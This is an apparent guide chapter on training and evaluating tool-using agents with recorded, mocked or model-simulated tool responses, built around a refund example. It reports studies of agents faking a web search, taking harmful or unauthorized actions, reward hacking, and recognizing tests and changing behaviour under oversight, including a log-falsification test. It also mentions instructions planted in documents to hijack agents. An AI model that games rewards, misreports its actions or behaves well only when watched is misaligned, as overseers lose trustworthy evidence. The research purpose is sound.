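Here μ is the probability that the recorded agent takes action *a*ᵢ after the history *h*ᵢ, and π is the same probability for the new agent. If the recorded agent reads the charge after a dropped connection in 10% of runs and the new agent does so in 90%, that step multiplies the weight by nine. If the recorded agent never reads the charge, there is no run to weight, and the method fails.

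In long episodes, the ratios multiply across steps. A ratio of only 1.2 at each of 20 steps produces a weight of about 38, so a few runs can dominate the result. Agents also write their actions as free text, so two agents are unlikely to take exactly the same action.

Ignoring the problem can give misleading results even when overall accuracy is high. Gonuguntla used logs to predict what would happen if one model took over a software-repair task from another partway through. The prediction was the result the second model had achieved when it did the whole task alone. It was correct in 97% to 100% of cases because almost every run failed. In all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success, the prediction was wrong. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but serious harm in agent runs is also rare, so high overall accuracy could hide the same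 weakness in predictions of harm.

A developer can close the most important gaps by recording more than one continuation from the same state. The table above lists four possible next actions, and the dropped refund may or may not have gone through, so covering one step takes eight recordings in the provider's test mode. Two steps take 32 and three take 128, so a stateful mock is usually less work beyond the first step or two. Before training, the developer should list the harmful and cautious actions available at the starting point and try each one in the environment. If any of them returns a miss where the real service would have answered, the developer can't yet use the environment to compare them.

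## Generating missing responses with a language model

When the recording has no response for a call and no mock covers it, the developer can have a language model write one. Such a tool simulator can answer any call and may need little more than the tool's documentation to set up. But it may return a convincing success message for a refund that the real service would have rejected.

### What a simulator receives

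The quality of a simulated response depends heavily on what the developer puts in the simulator's prompt.

| Input | What it provides | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Field names, types and documented errors | The response has the wrong format |
| The call's arguments | Which charge and how much | The response describes another charge |
| Examples of real calls | Typical values and error messages | Errors are vague or have the wrong code |
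| History of the episode | What the agent has already done | The charge still shows $0 refunded after a refund |
| Current state | Facts the agent has not seen | A $30 refund succeeds when only $20 remains |

A mock runs code that applies the transition rule *F* to stored data, so it produces both a response and a new state. A simulator usually produces only a response:

*r* ~ *P*(*r* | *d*, *c*, *h*)

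Here *d* is the documentation, *c* the call and *h* the history, if the developer includes it. The symbol ~ means that the model samples *r* from a range of plausible responses, so the same call can get different responses in different runs. Unless the developer stores the refund total separately, the model has to work it out from the earlier calls each time, and it guesses whatever is missing.

### StableToolBench and MirrorAPI

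StableToolBench (Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator as a last resort. The system first searched a cache for a saved response to the same tool and arguments. If there was none, it called the real service. If that call failed, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a response, using the tool's documentation and up to five real calls as examples. The system then saved the response, real or simulated, for later runs.

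This order, like any fallback that contacts the live service, suits only tools that look up information. Saving simulated responses keeps scores comparable between runs, which was the purpose of the benchmark, but it also repeats any mistakes in those responses.

The cache worked well mainly because earlier agents had made the same calls. With only the responses from the original benchmark, about 12% of calls had a match. After new experiments expanded the cache to 164,980 responses, 76% to 97% of calls had a match, with the lowest rate for models whose earlier runs were not in the original data.

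Guo and colleagues wanted plausible responses more than exact ones. If an agent asks about today's weather, for example, a reasonable temperature is good enough. Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 tools and judged the simulated ones more realistic overall. But nobody can tell whether a temperature or a refund total is correct from how reasonable it looks.

A year later, much of the same team trained a model for this job. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sent model-written requests to thousands of services on RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and recorded the responses. They kept about 10,000 failed calls so that the simulator would learn to reject bad arguments. GPT-4o wrote additional request and response pairs for services with few examples. The final training set had 95,272 pairs from 7,437 interfaces. For almost half of the pairs,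 another model wrote an explanation of how the service might have produced the response.

They compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter simulator with a prompted GPT-4o. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test calls | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls to services in the training data | 10–15 | 74–86 |
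| Successful calls to new services | 13 | 36 |
| Failed calls to new services | 11 | 90 |

Training helped most with services in the training data. The score for failed calls may be high only because many services share error messages. In a separate test on 158 tasks, agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real services, and clearly lower with GPT-4o as the simulator.

MirrorAPI has two weaknesses for consequential actions. First, its developers removed real responses that disagreed with the documentation, which cleaned up the data but also discarded examples of undocumented behavior. Second, the simulator receives only the request and the documentation, so in the refund example its input is identical for the reads at steps 1 and 3. With the randomness setting at zero, as in the developers' tests, it would return the same refund total both times.

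### OpenAI's tool-simulation experiment

In June 2026, OpenAI published an experiment in which the simulator had much more information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate how often a new model will misbehave after its release. They take real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next turn.

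Predicting how an unreleased model will behave is harder when it uses tools, because it cannot safely act on live systems. The test environment also affects the predictions. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test and production environments, although they suspect their sampling software more than the tools.

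For the tool experiment, they used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They sampled these uniformly from the sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original sessions. GPT-5.5 continued them, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with help from four sources:

- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 made the same call as before, the simulator could return the recorded result, and it could adapt the result for a similar call. It could also reproduce temporary outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.
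- **The matching codebase.** The simulator had the code as it was at the time, including files not yet under version control, in a container. It could run commands there and return the actual output, as long as they needed no network or other outside data.
- **Past calls and responses.** A searchable database from other conversations showed what each tool's responses usually look like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator could look up what a network call would probably have returned.

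The team then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two possible final turns, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. Each source the team tested helped by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

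The best possible result in this test is about 50%, because a judge that can't tell the two turns apart has to guess and will pick the simulated one half of the time. Here the judge picked the simulated turn in 11.6% of cases and the real one in 88.4%. A rate well above 50% would mean that the simulated turns had some feature that the judge wrongly associated with real ones.

A judge that cannot do the task at all would also score 50%. The 11.6% is evidence that this judge can do it, because it shows that the judge could recognize a weaker simulation. The team also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn. Even so, a stronger model or an engineer who knows the codebase might notice more than this judge did.

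A realistic response also doesn't prove that the simulator's state is correct. Suppose two simulators return "Refund accepted", but only one records the refund. The judge gets identical text from both. Even if the agent later reads the charge and gets a wrong total, a judge without the correct total may still rate the response as realistic.

Williams and colleagues point out that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. If the original agent refunded $30 immediately and the new one first asks about open disputes, the original run contains nothing about disputes. The copy of the code doesn't have this problem, because commands run there reflect whatever the agent has changed. There is no equivalent copy of a payment account unless the developer builds a mock.

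Read-only access to the live service is not enough on its own, because the live data doesn't include simulated changes. After a simulated refund, for example, the live account still shows $0 refunded, so the simulator has to combine the live data with the simulated refund. The simulator's lookups also reach the live service, so they need the same restrictions as any other outside connection.

In a test closer to the experiment's purpose, GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier sessions with simulated tools, and its rates of different kinds of misbehavior were similar to those in real internal use. This is good evidence that the simulation is useful for estimating misbehavior rates in coding work, where much of the state is in files that the simulator can copy. The test provides little evidence about tasks that involve payments or email.

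### Checking each response in SimSAT

Lee and colleagues check every simulated response before the agent sees it. Their system, SimSAT, gives the simulator the tool's specification, the call's arguments, the agent's task, the earlier calls to the same application, the details of an invented user, and the date and time. It then works as follows:

1. A program checks the arguments. If one is missing or has the wrong type, the agent gets an error and the model never runs.
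2. The model writes a response, and a program compares it with the schema, which lists the required fields and their types. If they don't match, the model tries again with a list of the errors.
3. The same model judges whether the response is correct and agrees with the earlier calls. If it finds a mistake, it rewrites the response.
4. If the response still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the run ends.

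The simulator's instructions also require realistic values and a mix of relevant and irrelevant items in lists. Without irrelevant items, a search for a customer's charges might return only the one to refund, and the agent would not have to choose. Telling the simulator about the task makes a similar problem more likely. If its prompt includes the fact that the agent should refund $30, it may generate a charge for which $30 is the right amount.

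To measure the simulator's quality, Lee and colleagues had a newer model judge 26,716 responses from 1,000 successful runs. It found 96.0% of them valid. The share was 88.7% for 469 reads whose correct response depended on an earlier write, which are the responses that matter most after a refund or a deletion.

The average run had about 27 calls, so at 96% accuracy per call, only about a third of runs would contain no errors if errors were independent (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33). Under the same assumption, three reads that followed writes would all be right about 70% of the time. But errors may cluster in a few runs, like misses in a recording. The sample contained only successful runs, and failed ones may well have more errors.

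The history is also deliberately limited to earlier calls to the same application, which keeps prompts short. After a refund through the payment tool, the simulator has no record of the refund when it generates the customer's inbox, so the receipt may be missing or show the wrong amount.

### How well models predict changes in state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested state directly instead of asking a judge whether responses looked right. It gave seven models the service's current data, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to write the response and list every change to the data. A program then ran the code and compared its results with the model's answer. The benchmark has 400 calls from 167 simulated services.

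The table shows how often the complete state was correct after the call. It also shows both scores for GLM-5, the model with the most accurate wording overall.

| Changes to the data | Calls | State correct, all seven models | GLM-5: wording correct | GLM-5: state correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 77% | 100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 92% | 24% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 90% | 28% |
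| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 90% | 2% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 60% | 4% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 70% | 28% |

The models almost never changed data that should have stayed the same, but they often failed to make the changes that a call required. For calls that required five changes, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response 90% of the time but got the state right only 2% of the time. So in at least 88% of those calls, an agent would have received the correct response while the underlying data was wrong.

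Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with the number of changes, because some large updates are simple. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar made ten changes that all followed one pattern, and most models got that right. Checking a one-time password made five different changes across three records, and every model failed.

Under the strict scoring, a single wrong timestamp makes the whole state wrong, and no model can predict exactly when a program will run. But such fields appeared in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of these failures have another cause. Models often left out new records, such as a log entry that the tool creates alongside the main change.

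The simulators also sometimes rejected valid requests or added results the agent hadn't requested. In one case, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations, made more than 11 days apart. One model rejected them as duplicates from the same minute, and three others reported valid latitudes as invalid. In another case, the agent requested an analysis of Toyota's stock, and the simulator added an analysis of Sony. A simulator that made similar mistakes with refunds could reject a valid refund or also refund a second customer.

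These models are no longer the newest, and Liu and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning in the main test. Reasoning made little difference for most of the models they retested. A small model trained specifically for the task was right 45.3% of the time overall, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but it also scored only 2% on calls with five changes.

EnvSimBench's results are much worse than SimSAT's 88.7% partly because the tests differ. SimSAT's judge checked whether a response was valid and consistent with the earlier ones, so many different responses could pass. EnvSimBench required every stored value to match. For a refund, the stricter test suits the amount, status and remaining balance, but not the exact second in a timestamp.

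### Code written from real calls

A language model can also write the simulator's code once, and the code then answers the calls. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang and colleagues used this approach for workplace and social media apps. They first sent valid calls to the real tools from test accounts. A model then changed the arguments to provoke errors, for example by leaving out required fields, exceeding limits or combining contradictory values. For each tool, a model used the recorded responses to write a Python program that reads and changes stored data.

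The comparison with the workplace app Lark described earlier also shows which way each version erred.

| Result | Code based on real calls | Simulation based on documentation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted | 23 | 12 |
| Correctly rejected | 24 | 17 |
| Wrongly accepted | 1 | 8 |
| Wrongly rejected | 2 | 13 |

The documentation-only version rejected about half of the valid calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits it invented. It also accepted eight of the 25 calls that the real app had refused. The researchers consider wrong acceptances the most harmful kind of error, and this would be true for an agent that issues refunds.

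The comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of code over prompting, because the baseline also lacked the recorded calls. A prompted simulator with the same recordings might have done better. With code, a developer can still read the rules, test them and run them millions of times without another model call.

### An invented success

The following example shows how a false response can pass several checks. A customer paid $80, and an employee refunded $60 of it last week. The agent doesn't know this. It requests another $30 without reading the charge first, and the simulator writes:

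```json
{"id": "re_D4", "charge": "ch_A1",
 "amount": 3000, "status": "succeeded"}
```

The real service would have refused, because only $20 remained.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Argument types | Pass | The charge ID is text and the amount is a whole number |
| Response schema | Pass | All the required fields are present |
| Agreement with earlier calls | Pass | No earlier call in the episode mentions the $60 |
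| Judge of realism | Probably a pass | It looks like any other successful refund |
| Refund balance, calculated by code | Fail | $60 + $30 is more than $80 |

If the agent had read the charge first, the history would contain the $60, and a model checking for consistency might have detected the problem, though it would still have to do the sum correctly. The code catches the mistake whether or not the agent has read anything, because it calculates from the stored refunds instead of the transcript.

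The check has to run before the agent sees the response. If the developer adds up the refunds only at the end of the episode, the agent may already have told the customer that $30 is on its way. The developer then has to discard the episode, because everything after that point follows from a refund that could not have happened.

### Leaving only the wording to the model

To run the balance check, the developer needs the stored refunds and the $80 rule. With those, code can determine the result of the refund without the model. The model is still useful for generating text that would be tedious to write by hand, such as customers' messages.

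| Code decides | The model can write |
|---|---|
| Whether a refund succeeds | An employee's explanation of the decision |
| Amounts, IDs, statuses and dates | A support message that mentions them |
| Whether and when a customer replies | The customer's wording and tone |
| Which documents exist and who can open them | The background text in a document |

The function below combines the two.

```
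function answer(call):
    result = mock.execute(call)       // updates the data
    if result needs no written text:
        return result

    text = saved_texts.find(result.text_id)
    if text does not exist:
        text = simulator.write(result.facts)
        if text changes or adds an amount, ID, date or status:
            text = standard_text(result.facts)
        saved_texts.put(result.text_id, text)

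    return result with text
```

Suppose the $30 refund fails and the customer complains a week later. The code determines whether and when the complaint arrives and that it concerns a missing $30, and the model writes the text. If the model adds that an employee had promised $50, the agent may act on a promise that isn't in the data, so the function replaces the message with a standard one. A program can reliably compare amounts and IDs, but it may miss an invented promise that contains no number, so a person or a second model should also check the text of important messages.

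The function saves each text so that the customer's message stays the same when the agent reopens it. The saved texts belong in the episode's snapshot with the rest of the data.

Code should control the state whenever a call changes something that a later call can read or the score depends on the result. A simulator can write the whole response for a lookup that changes nothing and doesn't affect the score, such as a search for general background information. *Firefly* is more cautious and has its simulator write responses only for calls that differ from saved ones in minor details.

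When neither the documentation nor the recordings show how the service would respond, a model will still produce a response, but only a guess. For a call that could cause harm, returning a temporary error is safer until the developer has tried the call in the provider's test mode and added the correct rule.

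## What the agent learns from the substitute

In reinforcement learning, a wrong response from the substitute can affect the agent's behavior in later episodes. If such responses repeatedly lower the agent's score when it checks a charge before refunding it, training makes the agent check less often.

### Evidence for the reward

| Evidence | What it shows in the refund example | What it can miss |
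|---|---|---|
| The mock's final data | One $30 refund on the right charge | Calls that failed, and changes the agent later reversed |
| Attempted calls | A second refund request with a new idempotency key | Whether the request took effect |
| A judge's reading of the transcript | Whether the agent told the customer the truth | Changes that the transcript doesn't mention |

*ClawsBench* scores only the final data. If an agent gives an outsider access to a confidential file and then revokes that access, the final data looks unchanged, although the outsider may have copied the file. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, saves the state after every tool call, so the scoring program can detect changes that the agent later overwrites.

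In Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues use both the database and the transcript to judge whether an agent completed its task. A program compares the database before and after the episode, and a language model reads that comparison together with the transcript. In one example, an agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to the duplicate. Every call succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the database showed that the original event had not changed. In another, the task was already done before the agent acted, so the data didn't change and the program alone would have reported a failure.

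They trained agents with the judge alone, the program alone and both together. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.5, 60.0 and 65.9 respectively on a test of tool calls. The combination was best or tied for best on every benchmark and model size. Judges are not fully consistent, though. When GPT-5.1 judged 100 episodes five times each, at least one verdict differed from the majority in 9.2% of the episodes.

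For refunds, the judge should assess only the agent's messages and never overrule the code on a double refund.

### Harmful attempts that return an error

When the agent requests a second refund and the replay returns an error, the final data still shows one $30 refund. A program that checks only the data gives the episode full marks, so training reinforces all of it, including the second request.

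The reward therefore has to count the attempt. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents with tools, counts a run as unsafe if the agent "proposes or executes" a forbidden side effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that guards that block forbidden calls can hide an agent's continued attempts. ClawsBench does not penalize agents for blocked attempts to open the databases.

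A suspicious tool call can be harmless. An agent asked to delete evidence might call a tool to find out what the evidence is, or to alert the compliance department. *Lumen-bench* (2026) starts with 17,791 cases in which a model called a tool. Removing read-only calls leaves 16,878, and removing calls with no meaningful arguments leaves 16,822. A language model then reads the request, the reply and the call together to decide whether the call was harmful. The first two filters remove only about 5% of cases, so the language model has to judge nearly all of them.

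Refunds allow a more exact rule, because the harm depends on a few fields. After an accepted refund, or one whose outcome is unknown, a new request for the same $30 with a new key is a harmful attempt. A retry with the original key is safe, and so is any read. The rule should apply whatever the substitute returns, unless a false response led the agent to make the request, in which case the environment is at fault.

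### Rewards for the refund example

Firefly and Agent World Model both train with a method called GRPO, which runs each task several times and compares the scores. An episode's advantage is

*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / σ

where *R* is the episode's reward, *R̄* the group's average and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in episodes with a positive advantage more likely and those in episodes with a negative advantage less likely.

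Suppose the company owes the customer $30 and the agent attempts the task eight times. It issues the correct refund in three attempts, issues it twice in one, and refuses in two. In the other two, it first requests a list of past refunds, which the recording doesn't contain, so the episode ends. A correct refund earns a reward of 1, a double refund −1 and a refusal 0. The table shows each attempt's advantage under four ways of scoring these two misses.

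| Outcome | Attempts | Misses discarded | Misses scored 0 | Misses scored −1 | Misses scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 3 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Double refund | 1 | −1.79 | −1.89 | −1.15 | −2.12 |
| Refusal | 2 | −0.45 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Miss after a careful check | 2 | None | −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.71 |

If the developer scores a miss as an ordinary failure, training discourages the check as much as it discourages refusing a refund that the company owes. If the developer scores it as a violation, training discourages the check as much as it discourages paying twice. If the developer scores it as a success, training rewards the agent for a task it never finished, and the agent could learn to cause misses on purpose.

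Agent World Model's judge labels environment errors separately from the agent's own failures, but both receive a reward of 0. In a group with some successes, 0 is below average, so the agent is penalized for environment errors too. Such errors are rare, but Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute most of them to specific actions by the agent. If those actions include unusual but sensible checks, the penalty could discourage the agent from making them, even at a low error rate.

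The reward for refusing has to depend on the starting data. If $60 of the charge has already been refunded, an agent that declines and explains why should receive a reward of 1. Without such episodes, the agent learns that refusing is never rewarded.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the agent cannot check the charge and has a probability *p* of causing a double refund if it acts. With a reward of 1 for success and −*c* for harm, acting has an expected reward of

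(1 − *p*) − *cp*

Refusing earns 0, so the agent gains on average by acting whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, that is any risk below 50%. To make the agent refuse at a risk of 1%, the developer would need a penalty of 99.

Large penalties distort the comparison within a group. With a penalty of 99 and the misses discarded, the advantage in the example is 0.46 for a correct refund and 0.43 for a refusal, so training reinforces both almost equally. A better approach is usually to let the agent remove the risk by reading the charge or asking an employee, and to confirm that those calls work in the substitute. An agent that checks first can then earn the full reward without risking the penalty.

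### When to discard an episode

Faults in the environment can spoil a significant share of training. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose early training runs often collapsed. In a sample of early episodes, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. After repairs brought the rate of wrong feedback below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

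Discarding affected episodes is only a partial remedy, and it depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | How to score the episode |
|---|---|
| The recording lacks a response that the real service would have given | Discard it and add the response |
| The charge falsely showed $0 refunded, and the agent refunded it again | Discard it and repair the mock |
| The agent requested a harmful refund before anything went wrong | Count the harm |
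| The developer planned an outage, as part of the test | Score it normally |
| The agent wrote an endless loop and ran out of time | Count it as a failure |

The developer should remove discarded episodes before calculating the group's average. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) does this for failures caused by the server, and explains that the reverse order is wrong because the false zero stays in the average even if the episode is left out of the update. In the example above, scoring the misses 0 and then removing them leaves advantages that add up to 0.76 instead of zero. Training would then still favor the remaining kinds of behavior over the check.

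The paper also says that when an agent runs its own code inside the environment, one can't always tell whether the agent or the server caused a failure. If the agent's mistake is counted as a server failure, the group looks better than it should. Failures are easier to judge with a refund mock because the agent only sends it requests, and the log shows which requests had no handler.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) is stricter and leaves out the whole group if the reward for any attempt is unknown. This discards usable episodes, but it avoids comparing only the attempts whose rewards are known. The loss is small if unknown rewards are rare. In one of the paper's runs, 11 training episodes had unknown rewards.

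With either method, the agent learns nothing about a check that always causes a miss. If every request for the list of past refunds ends in a discarded episode, the agent never learns that checking the list would have prevented a double refund. The developer should add the calls that most often cause discards to the mock and rerun the affected tasks.

In an evaluation, replacing only the runs interrupted by an outage can make an agent look better than it is. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that an agent runs for longer when it struggles with a task, so those runs are more likely to be interrupted. Replacing them gives the agent another chance at the tasks it finds hardest. The paper's method is to discard and rerun the whole block of tasks, including those that had already finished.

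Planned outages may make some attempts luckier than others. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies this with a simulated order service that includes a refund tool, temporary errors and rate limits. It compares giving every attempt at a task the same schedule of failures with giving each attempt its own.

A small calculation in the paper shows a drawback of a shared schedule, despite its apparent fairness. The calculation assumes eight attempts, each with an even chance of choosing the right action and a 10% chance that noise wipes out the reward. Sharing the noise reduces the variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards from 0.495 to 0.450. But it more than doubles the variance of the training update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058, because a single noise event can wipe out the rewards of all eight attempts. This is a one-step example, so a developer should try both shared and independent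 schedules before choosing one for long episodes.

### Safe through care or through inability

A low rate of harm is hard to interpret unless we also know how often the agent finishes the job, because an agent that cannot operate the refund tool will never refund anyone twice. ClawsBench reports both rates for its safety tasks, and the difference between them is clearest when the agents run without instructions for the services.

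| Model in OpenClaw | Unsafe, no instructions | Safe completion, no instructions | Unsafe, all instructions | Safe completion, all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 10% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 23% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 causes no harm without instructions, but it also completes no tasks. Between 39% and 65% of runs without instructions ended within three steps. With instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro causes harm in 10% of runs but completes 48% safely, which is much better evidence of care.

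The two rates don't add up to 100% because many runs end with neither harm nor a safe result. Such runs make up 52% of GPT-5.4's total, and some are refusals triggered by the mock's own warning message. Excluding them roughly corrects for inactivity and nearly eliminates GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harm makes up 15% of the remaining runs for GPT-5.4, 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

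An incapable agent can also appear to resist manipulation. In some tasks, a document or email contained planted instructions. Only one agent in the 7,224 runs explicitly recognized them as an attack. ClawsBench attributes the other cases of resistance to accidents, such as the agent never reaching the planted text.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same problem in a larger set of tests, which measured how often six models avoided forbidden tool calls. The rates ranged from 21% to 80%. Claude, the safest, made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, the range narrowed to 11% to 24%.

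The paper concludes that Claude's advantage is mostly tool avoidance. But many of the requests were attempts to provoke misuse, and declining one without calling a tool can be deliberate and correct. Counting only runs with tool calls excludes those refusals as well as the runs where the model was unable to carry out the request.

Matched pairs of tasks can separate the two. In one version of the refund task, the company owes $30 and the agent should pay it. In the other, the customer's request is identical, but the data shows that an employee has already refunded the $30. An agent that pays only in the first version has shown that it can use the tool and that it checks the data, while one that declines in both has shown neither. AgentBoundary reports task success, unsafe behavior and excessive refusal separately, so a good score on one measure cannot offset a bad score on another.

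Inability also complicates training, because an agent becomes more able to do harm as it learns to use its tools. In ClawsBench, giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only instructions for using the services raised its unsafe action rate in OpenClaw from 0% to 18%. In Google's own agent program, the rate with those instructions was 48%, and adding general safety and work rules lowered it to 33%. Harmful actions will therefore probably become more common at first when a developer trains an agent in a mock, even if the agent is no less careful than before.

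### Improvements in task skill

Several projects have shown that agents trained in substitutes do better on other tests. The table gives each model's score before and after training.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firefly*, 4 billion parameters | Its own held-out tasks | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| | τ²-Bench, retail | 49.1% | 62.7% |
| | τ²-Bench, airline | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| | τ²-Bench, telecom | 18.9% | 20.4% |
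| | MCP-Atlas | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| SimSAT, 9 billion parameters | AppWorld, standard test | 25.2% | 74.5% |
| | AppWorld, harder test | 15.4% | 65.4% |
| | OfficeBench, tasks with three apps | 46.4% | 60.0% |
| Agent World Model, 8 billion parameters | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| | τ²-Bench, all domains | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 11.2% |

The rows for different projects are not comparable because the models and methods differ. Firefly and Agent World Model used reinforcement learning. SimSAT trained its model to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, so the large gains on AppWorld partly reflect the stronger model's existing abilities.

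Firefly also tests imitation alone on its own tasks. A model trained on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 38.5%, three points below the result with reinforcement learning in the replay environment.

The other two projects give some idea of how much a consistent state contributes. When Lee and colleagues removed SimSAT's access to earlier calls, the model in the table still reached 58.7% on AppWorld's standard test, so about two thirds of its improvement there didn't depend on the simulator tracking changes. On OfficeBench's two-app tasks, though, training with this restricted simulator made two of the larger models worse than no training. One fell from 69.1% to 60.7%, whereas training with the full simulator raised it to 78.4%.

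Wang, Xu and colleagues compared training in their coded environments with training on the same tasks with GPT-5 writing the tool responses. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with GPT-5's responses scored 52.5 on the function-calling test, slightly below its score before training, and 31.3% on τ²-Bench. When trained in EnvScaler, a rival set of coded environments, the model scored 39.4% on τ²-Bench, higher than when trained in Wang and Xu's environments, but it did much worse on the function-calling test. The gains from Wang and Xu's environments on the function-calling test were concentrated in easy tasks, with 26.7 points on tasks with the fewest tool calls and 1.1 on those with the most.

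All these tests measure task skill, and some of that skill carries over to real software, since MCP-Atlas and MCP-Universe both use real tool servers. But a higher score means that the agent finished more tasks. It doesn't measure whether the agent would stop before issuing a harmful refund.

Part of the function-calling test checks whether a model declines when no suitable tool exists. Agent World Model's 8-billion-parameter agent fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on this part, even though its overall score rose. Wang, Xu and colleagues think their format reward is the likely cause. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the agent doesn't follow the tool-calling rules, which include listing the available tools at the start. An agent that refuses immediately can therefore score lower than one that tries the task and gets it wrong. Such a rule would teach a refund agent to act when it should decline.

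### Missing evidence on restraint

There is much less research on training agents to hold back. *TAP*, which trains agents on constructed hazards, comes closest, but it measures harm on benchmark tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small models on examples of both good and bad calls to reduce unnecessary calls, but adding the bad examples brought no improvement over ordinary training on the good ones.

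ClawsBench and AgentBoundary test agents' restraint, but neither trains agents to show restraint and then checks how they behave in real use. Wang, Xu and colleagues warn that their agents, which never practiced with access controls, could make unauthorized or irreversible changes. In their view, such agents need access-control training and human oversight before anyone uses them in production.

None of these studies shows that an agent that has learned to avoid destructive actions in a mock also avoids them on a live service. This evidence is hard to collect because a direct test would risk the harm that the mock exists to prevent. A provider's test mode offers a partial check, since it applies the provider's real rules without moving real money.

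Supervised use could provide stronger evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends that a person confirm every risky action an agent takes in production. If the company records which refunds the agent proposes and which the employee rejects, it can compare the rate of harmful proposals in production with the rate in the mock. The situations need to be similar, because the agent will make more harmful proposals in a mock full of constructed hazards than in ordinary work.

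### Whether the agent recognizes the substitute

An agent may also behave well in a mock because it believes somebody is testing it. In the OpenAI study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognize. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations that GPT-5.2 had produced, and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. They used another monitor to look for reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the model.

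| Source | Labeled as an evaluation | Contained reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated continuations of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in the scoring | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |

The detector labeled 99% to 100% of runs as evaluations across all the traditional tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations had few such signs because everything up to the model's last turn came from a real user.

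These figures do not show that agents mistake mocked services for real ones. They come from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, excluding business, API and coding-agent traffic, and the simulation replaced only the model's next turn. An agent in a refund environment sees dozens of responses from the substitute, any of which could reveal that the service is not real.

Tool errors are one likely cue that the agent is being tested. In discussing the study, its authors said that models may mention a possible test when a tool fails or something else unexpected happens, such as a file changing after the model last read it. This also happens in real use. But an environment that returns an error for every miss will produce far more errors than a live service does, and most of them will come just after the agent tries something new.

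Other cues are easier to remove. The Docker example for the refund agent calls its server "payments-mock" and its key "mock-only-7c1e", and an agent that can read its own settings will see both. A neutral hostname and a key in the provider's usual format work just as well, as long as the key is valid only on the mock. Developers should also look for customers called "Test User", dates that never change and refunds that always succeed instantly.

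Training may make agents more alert to such cues. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined part of the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model. During that part, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by release, and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model's motives had improved or it had stopped putting this reasoning into words.

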